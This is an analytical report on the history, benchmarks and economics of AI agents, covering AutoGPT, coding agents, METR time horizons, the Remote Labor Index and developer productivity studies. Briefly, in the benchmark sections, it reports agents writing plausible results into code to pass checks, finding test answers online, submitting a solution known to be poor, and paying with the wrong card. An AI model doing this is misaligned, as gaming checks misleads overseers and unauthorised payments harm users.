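In July 2025 OpenAI put Operator's browser controls into a new product, ChatGPT agent, and it closed Operator at the end of August. A year later it removed ChatGPT agent as well and directed users to ChatGPT Work and a separate cloud browser. OpenAI kept offering browser control each time, so these closures are better evidence of how it packaged its products than of whether the agents worked. Another company, Manus, was also selling a computer-use agent by 2025.

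Open-source agents had a revival too. In early 2026 OpenClaw drew a crowd similar to AutoGPT's, nearly three years after the first wave.

### Coding agents

Software suited agents better than most of the work people had tried to give AutoGPT. A faulty program, unlike an invented weather report, often crashes or fails a test, so the agent can read the error message and try again.

The Anthropic addendum describes how Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled jobs such as fixing a crash reported by a user of an open-source program. The model writes a short script that reproduces the crash, so it can check whether the fault is still there. It then searches the program's files for the cause, edits the code and runs the script. If the crash happens again, it makes another edit, and it continues until it generates a final answer.

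This example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a test of real problems that users had reported in popular Python projects. The test grades each answer by running checks, hidden from the agent, that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 33.4 per cent for the version released four months earlier at the same price. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of the previous generation, solved 7.2 per cent.

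A single success rate does not show whether an agent would solve the same problem again. Anthropic also reported results on TAU-bench, a simulation of customer service, which has a stricter measure named pass^k:

```
pass^k = share of tasks that the agent completes in all of k attempts
```

Claude's ordinary success rate on retail tasks, known as pass^1, was 69.2 per cent. The share of tasks it would complete eight times out of eight could range from about 5 per cent (0.692^8 ≈ 0.05), if it had the same chance of success on every attempt at every task, to 69.2 per cent, if it always completed some tasks and always failed the others. Real agents fall somewhere in between, and a shop would need to know where before leaving its refunds to one.

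Eric Simons, who runs the company StackBlitz, described how better models made a new coding tool possible in 2024. According to Understanding AI, StackBlitz tried early that year to build a tool that would write whole apps from a description, but the models "just weren't good enough" at producing accurate code. It tested newer models in the middle of the year, found them good enough, and built Bolt.new. Simons was promoting a product, but he gave much of the credit to other companies' models, which makes his account of their improvement easier to believe.

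Bolt.new, Lovable and Replit were for people with little or no programming experience. Anthropic introduced Claude Code for professional programmers in February 2025, and competing tools included Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules. A programmer can describe a bug or a new feature, let the agent search and edit the project's files, and then review the changes.

Claude Code and Codex, the two best-known coding agents, have fairly simple scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes Codex as a loop that takes one action after another, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but it can start helper agents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both come with long, detailed prompts that include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

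### Training on whole tasks

Lee attributes the return of agents to a change in how companies trained their models. The first stage of training is a kind of imitation, in which the model learns to continue text as its human authors did. Understanding AI illustrates where imitation goes wrong with an experiment that Stephane Ross ran around 2009 as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University.

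Ross recorded himself playing SuperTuxKart, a racing game, and trained a neural network to press the buttons he would have pressed. He played well and stayed near the middle of the road, so his recordings contained very few examples of steering back from the edge. When the network made a small mistake, it reached a position it had hardly ever seen in training, which made another mistake more likely, and before long the car drove off the track. In a 2011 paper, Ross and his supervisor Drew Bagnell described this problem as compounding errors.

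They solved it by letting the network drive while Ross pressed the buttons he would have pressed in its place. The network then had examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, and after a few laps of training it could stay on the road. The method would not work for language models, because they can go wrong in far more ways than a racing car and there are not enough people to correct every mistake.

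Reinforcement learning replaces the human teacher with a score. Applied to a job with many steps, it works roughly like this:

```
repeat many thousands of times:
    give the model a task whose result a program can check
    let it act, see the result and act again until it stops
    reward = 1 if the final result passes the check, otherwise 0
    adjust the model to make the steps of successful attempts
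        more likely and those of failed attempts less likely
```

Nobody has to specify the right steps. If the model succeeds more often when it rereads an error message than when it repeats the same command, training makes rereading more common. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a similar change when it trained its R1 model this way on mathematics and programming problems. R1's answers grew longer, and it began to go back over its reasoning and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not programmed it to do so. As Lee points out, the text R1 first learned from probably included examples of people doing this.

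This training works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Suppose a company lets a model try each task 16 times. If the model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 56 per cent. If it succeeds as rarely as AutoGPT did on GAIA's medium questions, once in 245, the chance is about 6 per cent, and nearly all the computing time goes into attempts that teach the model very little. Better starting models therefore made reinforcement learning more productive, and reinforcement learning then improved those models further.

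It also works best where a program can check the answer. A program can run code or compare a mathematical result with the right one, but there is no simple test for a good legal brief or market report. This may be partly why coding agents became useful sooner than agents for general business tasks.

Lee thinks that compounding errors also explain why AutoGPT and BabyAGI drifted off their tasks. This fits the weather runs in LangChain's documentation, where one odd task led to another. But the programs had other faults too. For example, BabyAGI left a wind speed out of the model's prompt, so the model could not have used it, however well trained it was.

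GPT-4 had also been through some reinforcement learning. At the time, OpenAI had people compare pairs of answers, trained a second model to predict which answer they would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. That teaches a model to give replies that people like. In 2024, companies did much more training that rewarded correct results at the end of long chains of reasoning or action. They were also giving models longer context windows and better vision during these years, so the timing alone does not prove that reinforcement learning made the difference.

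### Changing the model or the scaffold

Researchers can separate the two explanations by holding one part of the agent fixed and changing the other. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale. They ran nine models on nine tests, with more than one scaffold on several tests. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Princeton University publishes the results and later additions online.

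GAIA, the test on which AutoGPT did badly in 2023, is the clearest example. The leaderboard's pages for *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* and *DeepSeek R1* both include results for the same two scaffolds. These are Open Deep Research, which Hugging Face built for finding information on the web, and a general-purpose scaffold by the Princeton team. The table shows the number of correct answers to the 165 questions with public answers, calculated from the published percentages.

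| | Open Deep Research | Princeton's general scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 41 (25%) | 50 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51 (31%) | 123 (75%) |

Compared with the weakest combination of model and scaffold, a better scaffold alone added nine correct answers, a better model alone added ten, and changing both added 82. The improvement can't be divided into separate shares for the model and the scaffold, because each helped much more when combined with the other. AutoGPT with GPT-4 had correctly answered eight of the same 165 questions.

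The second example is CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent receives the code and data from a scientific paper and must get the code running and answer questions about the results. The Princeton team had built a scaffold, CORE-Agent, for this test. In December 2025, after a tip from the researcher Nicholas Carlini, the team tried Claude Code instead and published the comparison as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

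| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Each column uses a single scaffold. With Claude Code, the newest model solved almost twice as many tasks as Opus 4.1, so the model clearly mattered. The rows show that the scaffold mattered too, since Opus 4.5 rose from 42 to 78 per cent when the team changed only the scaffold. Anyone who tested the models only with CORE-Agent would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse than Opus 4.1.

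Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. If the test set has 45 tasks, as the scores suggest, the nine-point gap between Opus 4.1's two results is only four tasks. Sonnet 4.5's leaderboard page also lists 38 per cent with CORE-Agent, while the December post lists 44. Opus 4.5's gain of about 16 tasks is too large to be an accident of this kind.

The Princeton team did not know why Opus 4.5 gained so much. It suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. If the first suggestion is right, it becomes harder with each generation to tell how much of an agent's performance comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, because companies are training the two to fit each other.

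The team also found that the automatic grader had rejected several correct answers. After checking them by hand, the team raised the score of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code to 95 per cent and declared the test solved. That figure cannot be compared with the others in the table, which come from the automatic grader.

METR, formerly ARC Evals, got a different result. It normally tests models with its own two scaffolds. One is a simple loop named ReAct, after the 2022 method. The other, Triframe, prompts the model for advice and several possible actions before each step, has it rate the actions and carries out the one rated highest. Many people suspected that commercial coding agents would do much better than these scaffolds, so METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex and compared the results with its earlier tests.

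Neither commercial scaffold was clearly better. METR recalculated the results on many random resamplings of its data to estimate how much they depended on luck. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. METR also raised Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens per attempt in case Claude Code needed more, but the result barely changed.

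The transcripts suggest one reason. METR's tasks run without a human, while Claude Code and Codex are mostly meant for people who check the work as it proceeds. GPT-5 with Codex ended some runs by offering to make further changes "if you want", although no user was there to answer. In one run, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code made a four-step plan and worked through it. It became clear only at the last step that the solution was poor, but the agent submitted it anyway.

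METR and the Princeton team probably disagree because they compared different things. METR compared working scaffolds with each other, while the Princeton results include combinations in which the scaffold let the model do much less than it was capable of. A good scaffold therefore seems necessary, but it can be simple. ReAct was enough for Opus 4.5 in 2026, whereas GPT-4 had failed most of ARC Evals' tasks with the same kind of loop. This suggests that better models were the main cause of the return, although AutoGPT's scaffold, which had very little space for history, would have held back a better model too.

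### Longer tasks

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. METR uses its two general scaffolds for most of these measurements, so differences in time horizon between models come mainly from the models rather than the scaffolds.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, the model behind the 2023 wave. It gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released with Claude Code in February 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's tasks differ from GAIA's, but GPT-4's horizon is consistent with the GAIA results, since even the easiest GAIA level took people about seven minutes.

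These figures are less exact than they look. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Two months later it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A model with a five-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so a person cannot hand over five hours of work and expect to get it back finished. METR's tasks also have results that can be scored, unlike much office work. Still, corrections of 20 per cent are far too small to explain the growth from minutes to hours.

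### Finishing the task and staying in scope

Computer use improved as well. Steel.dev, a website that tracks agent tests, lists 85.4 per cent as the best OSWorld score, by Claude Mythos Preview. This is above the 72.4 per cent for people and nearly six times Anthropic's first result. The best score listed for OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor, is 62.6 per cent, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev's entry does not specify whether this score counts only finished tasks or includes credit for partly finished ones. An agent that did nine-tenths of every task would score 90 per cent with partial credit and zero without it.

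Claude Opus 4 had the best GAIA result in an early version of Princeton University's table, *GAIA Benchmark*, at 64.8 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 later scored 74.5 per cent, the figure in the comparison above, and remains top of Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. That leaderboard no longer shows how well the best agents perform, because the team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. Hugging Face's separate leaderboard includes newer agents, the best of which now match people. However, several of its leading entries combine models from competing companies, so their scores do not show how much any one model has improved.

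High scores can also include answers that an agent did not work out. Kapoor and colleagues searched the records of their runs and identified eight cases on another web test, AssistantBench, in which the agent had found the answers online. GAIA's 165 validation answers are public, so agents could find those too. On two scientific tests, some agents wrote a plausible result directly into their code to pass the checks.

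The records also show that on the two scientific tests, agents almost never got through a run without a failed tool call, even when they solved the task. Runs in which the agent corrected such a mistake were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. Correction may not have caused the success, because stronger models may be better at both, but the result fits the earlier calculation, in which the repair rate determined whether a 50-step job was feasible.

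Some failures do much more harm than others. In flight-booking tests, Kapoor and colleagues found agents paying with the wrong credit card. Most of the scores above measure only whether an agent finishes a task, not whether it stays within what the user has authorised. On the web tests, an agent that leaks the user's card details scores zero, the same as one that declines to answer.

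## Economic usefulness in 2023 and in 2026

A benchmark gives an agent the same credit for a finished task whether the run cost ten cents or $100, but a customer cares about the difference. A tool is economically useful if it produces more value than the best alternative would, after its user has paid for running it, checking its work and repairing its mistakes. If s is the agent's success rate on some kind of job and V is the value of a finished job, an attempt is worth making when:

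```
s × V  >  running + checking + repairs
```

"Repairs" is the average cost per attempt of putting right whatever the agent got wrong.

The attempt must also beat the alternative. Suppose that a freelancer would reliably do the job for a price P. A customer who tries the agent first, and hires the freelancer only if it fails, always pays for running and checking, and pays P in a share 1 − s of cases. If failed work can simply go in the bin, trying the agent first is cheaper when:

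```
running + checking + (1 − s) × P  <  P

which is the same as:   running + checking  <  s × P
```

On a $200 job, an agent that succeeds 5 per cent of the time saves an average of $10 in freelancers' fees, so it is worth using only if running it and checking its work cost less than $10 in total. At a 95 per cent success rate, the limit is $190.

### The cost of a finished task

An agent with a success rate of s needs 1/s attempts on average to finish a task, so the cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by s. For example, if a 50-step AutoGPT run costs $14.40, as Xiao estimates, and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, as AutoGPT did on GAIA, a finished task would cost $14.40 / 0.05 = $288, not counting the cost of checking it.

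Xiao's run used 320,000 tokens of prompts and 80,000 of replies. Princeton University's agent researchers recorded token prices in September 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens for prompts and $75 for replies. At those prices, the same run would cost $10.80. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model priced at $0.10 and $0.40, it would cost about six cents. The table combines these prices with three assumed success rates. The lower half adds $10 per attempt for checking, based on 15 minutes of a person's time at $40 an hour.

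| Cost per finished task | 5% success | 50% success | 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | $288 | $28.80 | $15.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025 | $216 | $21.60 | $11.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, September 2025 | $1.28 | $0.13 | $0.07 |
| GPT-4, with checking | $488 | $48.80 | $25.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with checking | $416 | $41.60 | $21.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with checking | $201 | $20.13 | $10.59 |

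Better success rates matter far more than the lower price of a leading model. Raising the success rate from 5 to 95 per cent divides the cost per successful result by 19, while switching from GPT-4 to Opus 4.1 reduces it by a quarter. Even a very cheap model doesn't make an unreliable agent useful, because someone still has to look through 20 results to find the good one.

The cost of checking answers can change which of two models is cheaper per correct answer. On a test of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 30 per cent. GPT-5 cost about five times as much to run, or about 4.5 times as much per correct answer. If checking each answer costs another $10, GPT-5 becomes the cheaper model whenever one of its runs costs less than about $1.43.

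The formula for cost per success assumes that another attempt might work, but if the agent has no way to log in to a website it needs, every attempt will fail. The formula also assumes that the user notices failures. If an agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time and each failure does $500 of damage, for example by booking the wrong flight, repairs add an average of $25 to every attempt, which is more than the run costs on any model in the table.

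### Paid work in 2023

The table below uses AutoGPT's GAIA results to compare it roughly with the alternatives people had in 2023. AutoGPT's runs took about 8 to 12 minutes, enough for around 50 calls to GPT-4 at ten seconds each. The table assumes that such a run cost $5.40, the lowest of the earlier estimates for GPT-4, that a person earns $30 an hour, and that a single call to GPT-4 fills the context window and costs $0.288.

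| Cost per correct GAIA answer | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | $37.50 | $1,323 |
| One call to GPT-4 | $3.16 | $11 |
| A person | $3.62 | $5.72 |

These costs exclude checking the answers. Including it would make AutoGPT look worse, since far more of its answers were wrong. The Level 2 figure is based on one correct answer in 245, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. Even so, AutoGPT would have been a poor choice for this kind of question at almost any plausible price.

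Most people did not use AutoGPT to answer questions like GAIA's, however. Some users praised its market research. A $5 run that saved someone an hour of research would have been worth the money if checking the report did not cancel out the savings, but users rarely recorded how long they spent on research or checking.

The accounts by Kahn, Tom's Hardware and Chatterjee contain no well-documented case of AutoGPT or BabyAGI earning its user money or replacing paid work. How much this proves depends on how likely such a case was to become known. Suppose that 100 users had made a substantial profit and that each had a 5 per cent chance of publishing proof that journalists noticed. The chance of hearing from none of them would be 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent. With only ten such users, it would be 60 per cent. The lack of documented cases is therefore fairly good evidence that profitable runs were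 uncommon, but weak evidence that there were none.

The lack of public reports is even weaker evidence that there were no small or private benefits. Someone who saved an hour on a list of shoe manufacturers had no reason to publish proof, and a company that had found a profitable use had a reason to keep quiet. Reworkd's decision to give up on general-purpose agents by July 2023 is better evidence of absence, since a company with so many users had a strong incentive to look for a use that people would pay for.

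### Freelance projects

By late 2025 researchers could test agents directly on work that clients had paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and three people compared its work with the professional's. The agent succeeded if at least two judged that a reasonable client would accept its work.

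Manus did best, completing six projects, or 2.5 per cent, while ChatGPT agent completed 1.3 per cent. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, so they were cheaper than average. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 per cent of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 36 per cent. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the brief called for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

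An evaluator took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a deliverable, which costs $7.60 at $40 an hour. A 2.5 per cent chance of saving $200 is worth only $5, so a client with a typical project in October 2025 would have lost money by trying the best agent first, even if the agent had been free.

The success rate has since risen about sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the increase to July 2026 and puts the top score at 16.1 per cent, a negligible difference. A 15.8 per cent chance of saving $200 is worth $31.60. After paying $7.60 for checking, the client can spend up to $24 on the run and still break even on average.

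It is unclear whether Fable 5 costs less than $24 per project. The Center for AI Safety limited it to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more, and chose limits that most projects would not reach. If every run cost the full $150, trying Fable 5 first would save money only on projects priced above about $1,000, so some clients with expensive projects could already benefit. Whether it would save money on a $200 project depends on the average spend, which the Center did not publish.

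Checking is probably harder for a real client than for the evaluators, who had a professional's version for comparison. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D model, and a client who looked only at the picture would have been satisfied. Software can't yet do the checking. The Center's automated judge, tuned on older models, accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 per cent.

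Part of the improvement also came from the set-up around the models. The newer tests gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. This hardly matters to customers, who can use the same kind of set-up if it is worth the money. The success rate didn't fall as projects got longer, unlike in METR's tests. Agents failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished some that take people hours. If that holds for later models, the largest savings will be on long and expensive projects.

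*Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues, excludes work that involves talking to a client or working in a team. It also excludes back-end programming, which means writing the code that runs on a company's servers, so it may understate what agents can do in software. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to go with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that agents could take over whole professions.

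### Offices and consumers

Companies were using more agents by 2026, but the effect on their profits was hard to find. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of organisations in May and June for the consultancy McKinsey's report *The state of AI in 2026*. At organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent of respondents said they were scaling agents, meaning they had moved beyond trials in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent.

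Only 37 per cent of all respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. The share that reported a significant effect, with at least 5 per cent of profit due to AI, was also flat, at about 6 per cent. Yet 80 per cent said that AI had made them personally more productive. About a fifth said that running costs limited how much their organisation used AI.

The flat profit figure is weaker evidence against agents than it first appears. The question covered every kind of AI, including chatbots, and the whole sample, while agent use grew only in large organisations. The figure also counts how many organisations benefited, not how much, so it would stay the same if those already benefiting had doubled their gains. It does suggest that the spread of agents had not yet led many more organisations to profit from AI. All of these answers are respondents' own estimates,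 and managers who have just paid for a new system may misjudge its benefits.

In its review of 2025, the London business newspaper City AM reported that agents often created work for staff, who had to override them, audit them and clean up after them. These are the checking and repair costs in the formula, and a count of companies using agents doesn't include them. City AM also reported a large saving at the software company Salesforce, whose head, Marc Benioff, said he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because agents meant he needed fewer people. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer, because customers soon complain if a company cuts too many support staff. But Salesforce sells agents, so Benioff had an incentive to credit them with the cuts.

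Consumers were harder to keep. According to The Information, a technology news site, ChatGPT agent had four million paying weekly users around its launch in July 2025, about 11 per cent of ChatGPT's paying users. A few months later it had fewer than one million. OpenAI had hoped that 10 per cent of all weekly ChatGPT users, or 68 million people, would adopt it. Over the same period the company halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion. The usage figures come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the project, but unlike the totals for AgentGPT, they show how many people were still using the product months later.

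The same person said that people did not know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that problems with speed, reliability and security also contributed. These explanations are hard to separate, because a user who has to watch an agent spend ten minutes ordering groceries, and then check the basket, may reasonably decide that the product has no purpose. These users had already paid for their subscriptions, so the price of another attempt did not drive them away, but each attempt still took their time and risked a mistake.

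Agent usage recovered in the form of coding and office tools. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's coding agent Codex and its newer office agent, ChatGPT Work, had about 10 million weekly users between them, and that more than a million people were using Codex for work outside software. These are OpenAI's own estimates and include people who don't pay. They show that some office workers found a use for an agent built for programmers, but they don't measure how much it was worth to them.

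### Coding

The evidence that coding agents are useful is much stronger, although the first result was negative. METR (2026) reports that, in an earlier trial, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 per cent slower between February and June 2025. METR started a larger experiment with newer tools that August, but could not get a reliable estimate because so many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. METR believes that these refusals make its estimate of the speed-up too low. The refusals also suggest that developers find the tools useful, though some may prefer them because they make the work less tiring, without increasing output.

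*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

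Some of that rise had causes other than the tools. To estimate the part due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by only about 12 per cent when a developer first adopted the tools, and the rest of the increase came with continued use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave an average effect of adoption of roughly 14 to 18 per cent, and one of these results was not statistically significant.

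The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes and new features increased faster than routine maintenance. The gain was 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022, but 12 per cent in older ones, too small to distinguish from chance. A company with an old codebase should expect a smaller gain, and most commercial software is not new.

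Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. At the April rate, that is more than $10,000 a year per developer, compared with the $10 that one AutoGPT user regretted losing. This spending is revenue for the seller, but the developers were not using their own money and had a target to meet, so it doesn't by itself prove that the work was worth the cost.

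If AI multiplied output by 1.46, then roughly 14 of the 44.3 monthly pull requests were additional, and each cost about $61 in Claude Code. If a developer costs an employer $12,000 a month, each pull request in early 2025 cost about $570. Claude Code would therefore pay for itself if an additional pull request were worth about a ninth as much as an earlier one, not counting the cost of Cursor or of reviewing the extra code.

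Reviewing became the bottleneck as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company handed much of the checking to other AI tools. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but that measure would not capture slower damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain. He and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was unusually well placed to benefit, and they do not claim to have measured the value of the added code.

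*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer to measuring that value. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. Many developers who appeared not to use AI were by then using it privately, so the study matches each adopter with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work on their own. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version made available to users.

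| Measure | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at every stage, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the human work still needed between writing code and releasing it. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the formula for one stage is:

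```
output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × effort^−3)^(−1/3)

twice the code, same effort:      output × 1.21
unlimited code, same effort:      output × 1.26
```

Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and adding even more code cannot raise it by more than 26 per cent in total unless people also do more or agents take over some of their work.

In the table, pull requests rose by 150 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, so each additional pull request contributed about a fifth as much to releases as an earlier one. At He's company, an additional pull request had to be worth one-ninth as much as an earlier one to cover the cost of Claude Code. A fifth is above that threshold, but not by enough to be confident that the gain covers reviewers' time as well. The comparison also mixes two groups of developers, and a release may be worth a great deal or nothing.

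The extra software has been hard to see outside the companies that write it. Demirer and colleagues found more new programs on most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months had not increased on any of them. Either many of the new apps were poor or users had not yet found them, and the data cannot show which. These figures leave out software that companies build for themselves, which may account for much of the value. In the McKinsey survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

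Answer.AI's *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about counts of releases. Software packages created after ChatGPT came out received about 13 updates in their first year, compared with six for those created in 2014. But the figure had already reached ten by 2019, well before modern coding tools, so AI cannot explain most of the increase.

### Whether the enthusiasm was justified

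In spring 2023, enthusiasm for the programs far exceeded their usefulness at the time. For a small-business consultant who believed he had a team of tireless agents, the program would usually cost more per correct answer than a person, and he would have to check its work himself. It may have been worth the cost for an occasional research report. The businesses and sales campaigns in the videos needed far more reliable agents than anyone had.

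It is fairer to judge people who were excited about the future by what they could reasonably have expected. In April 2023 they knew that GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 and that several of AutoGPT's faults, such as its short context and missing tools, had obvious remedies. Xiao thought the program impractical but still believed it pointed in a promising direction. Those who expected useful agents within a few years were right about coding, where companies now pay large monthly bills for them and developers resist giving them up. Those who predicted useful agents by Christmas were wrong, and the later success doesn't justify every other forecast from that spring, because nobody could then know how quickly reliability would improve.

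The forecasts were least accurate about which kinds of work agents would do. Most of the excitement was about general assistants that would run errands, do research and manage a business, and in 2026 there is still little evidence that agents are useful for these tasks. Hobbyists were not the only people to make this mistake. Around the start of 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". He had seen better models and far more usage data than anyone outside the company. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent lost most of its paying users before the end of the year.

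## Cultural and market explanations of the wave

In spring 2023 people put a lot of work into autonomous agents that were not yet useful enough to justify it. A cultural explanation is that they enjoyed the work, wanted other developers' respect or believed that AI ought to act by itself. A market explanation is that they expected to be paid for it eventually. Richards and Nakajima gave reasons of both kinds.

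### Motive and opportunity

Cultural drivers are reasons for building that do not depend on expected payment, such as curiosity, status or a shared picture of what AI should be. Market drivers depend on present or expected payment. Users pay for the work an agent does, while investors buy part of a company that may find paying users later. Newsletter writers, video makers and course teachers earn money from an audience, so a program that makes for a good video is worth their time even if it does nothing useful.

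None of these motives was new in March 2023. Latent Space mentions a 2021 demonstration in which Sharif Shameem had GPT-3 operate the Chrome browser to buy AirPods. A year later, Nat Friedman's NatBot showed how a model could reserve a restaurant table from one typed instruction. Technical opportunity explains the timing of the wave better than motive does, because agents had become cheap and easy to try. GPT-4 was better than its predecessors, and one call cost less than 50 cents even if it filled the context window.

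A simple formula shows how motive and opportunity fit together. Suppose that a person builds an agent when:

```
E + p × V  >  C
```

Here E is the value of the enjoyment, learning and status, V is the payment if the project succeeds, p is the chance of success, and C is the time and money required. Cultural drivers raise E, market drivers raise p × V, and a technical opportunity lowers C. In spring 2023 C was often a weekend and a few dollars, so either E or p × V alone could outweigh it. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which motive led someone to start a project, because a free program written in a weekend looks the same either way.

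### Why the market might want agents

Demand-pull is the idea that customers' needs lead to new technology. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) reviews the studies that seemed to confirm it. Myers and Marquis found in 1969 that market factors were the primary reason for 45 per cent of successful innovations, manufacturing factors for 30 per cent and a technical opportunity for only 21 per cent. They concluded that three-quarters of innovations were responses to demand, but that figure is possible only if the manufacturing cases are included. Utterback's 1974 summary of earlier research put the share at 60 to 80 per cent.

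Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, criticized these studies for defining demand too broadly. Because people have endless wants, a researcher can always find one behind an invention. Mowery and Rosenberg proposed a stricter test, which Chidamber and Kon describe as a demonstrable shift in the demand curve. This means customers must be willing to buy more than before at the same price.

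Most people would like an assistant to run their errands, but that wish is old and cannot explain the burst of activity around AutoGPT in spring 2023. Little evidence suggests that demand in the stricter sense had shifted. AgentGPT attracted many people, but its makers had moved on to another product by July. Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that innovations need demand but denied that demand is sufficient, and they complained that the studies concentrated on how inventions spread instead of how they began.

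Another market argument is specific to AI. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he began years before AutoGPT, the independent writer Gwern Branwen distinguishes tool AIs, which give people information to act on, from agent AIs, which act themselves. Google Maps is a tool because it displays a route and leaves the driving to the user. The user wants to arrive, and directions are only a substitute for that, so Gwern expects customers to pay more for a system that delivers the result itself.

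He adds that people slow a process down, and that this matters more as the AI improves. Suppose that a person and a program each account for half the time a job takes, and the program then becomes k times faster:

```
time with the person:            0.5 + 0.5/k
time without the person:         0.5/k
gain from removing the person:   k + 1
```

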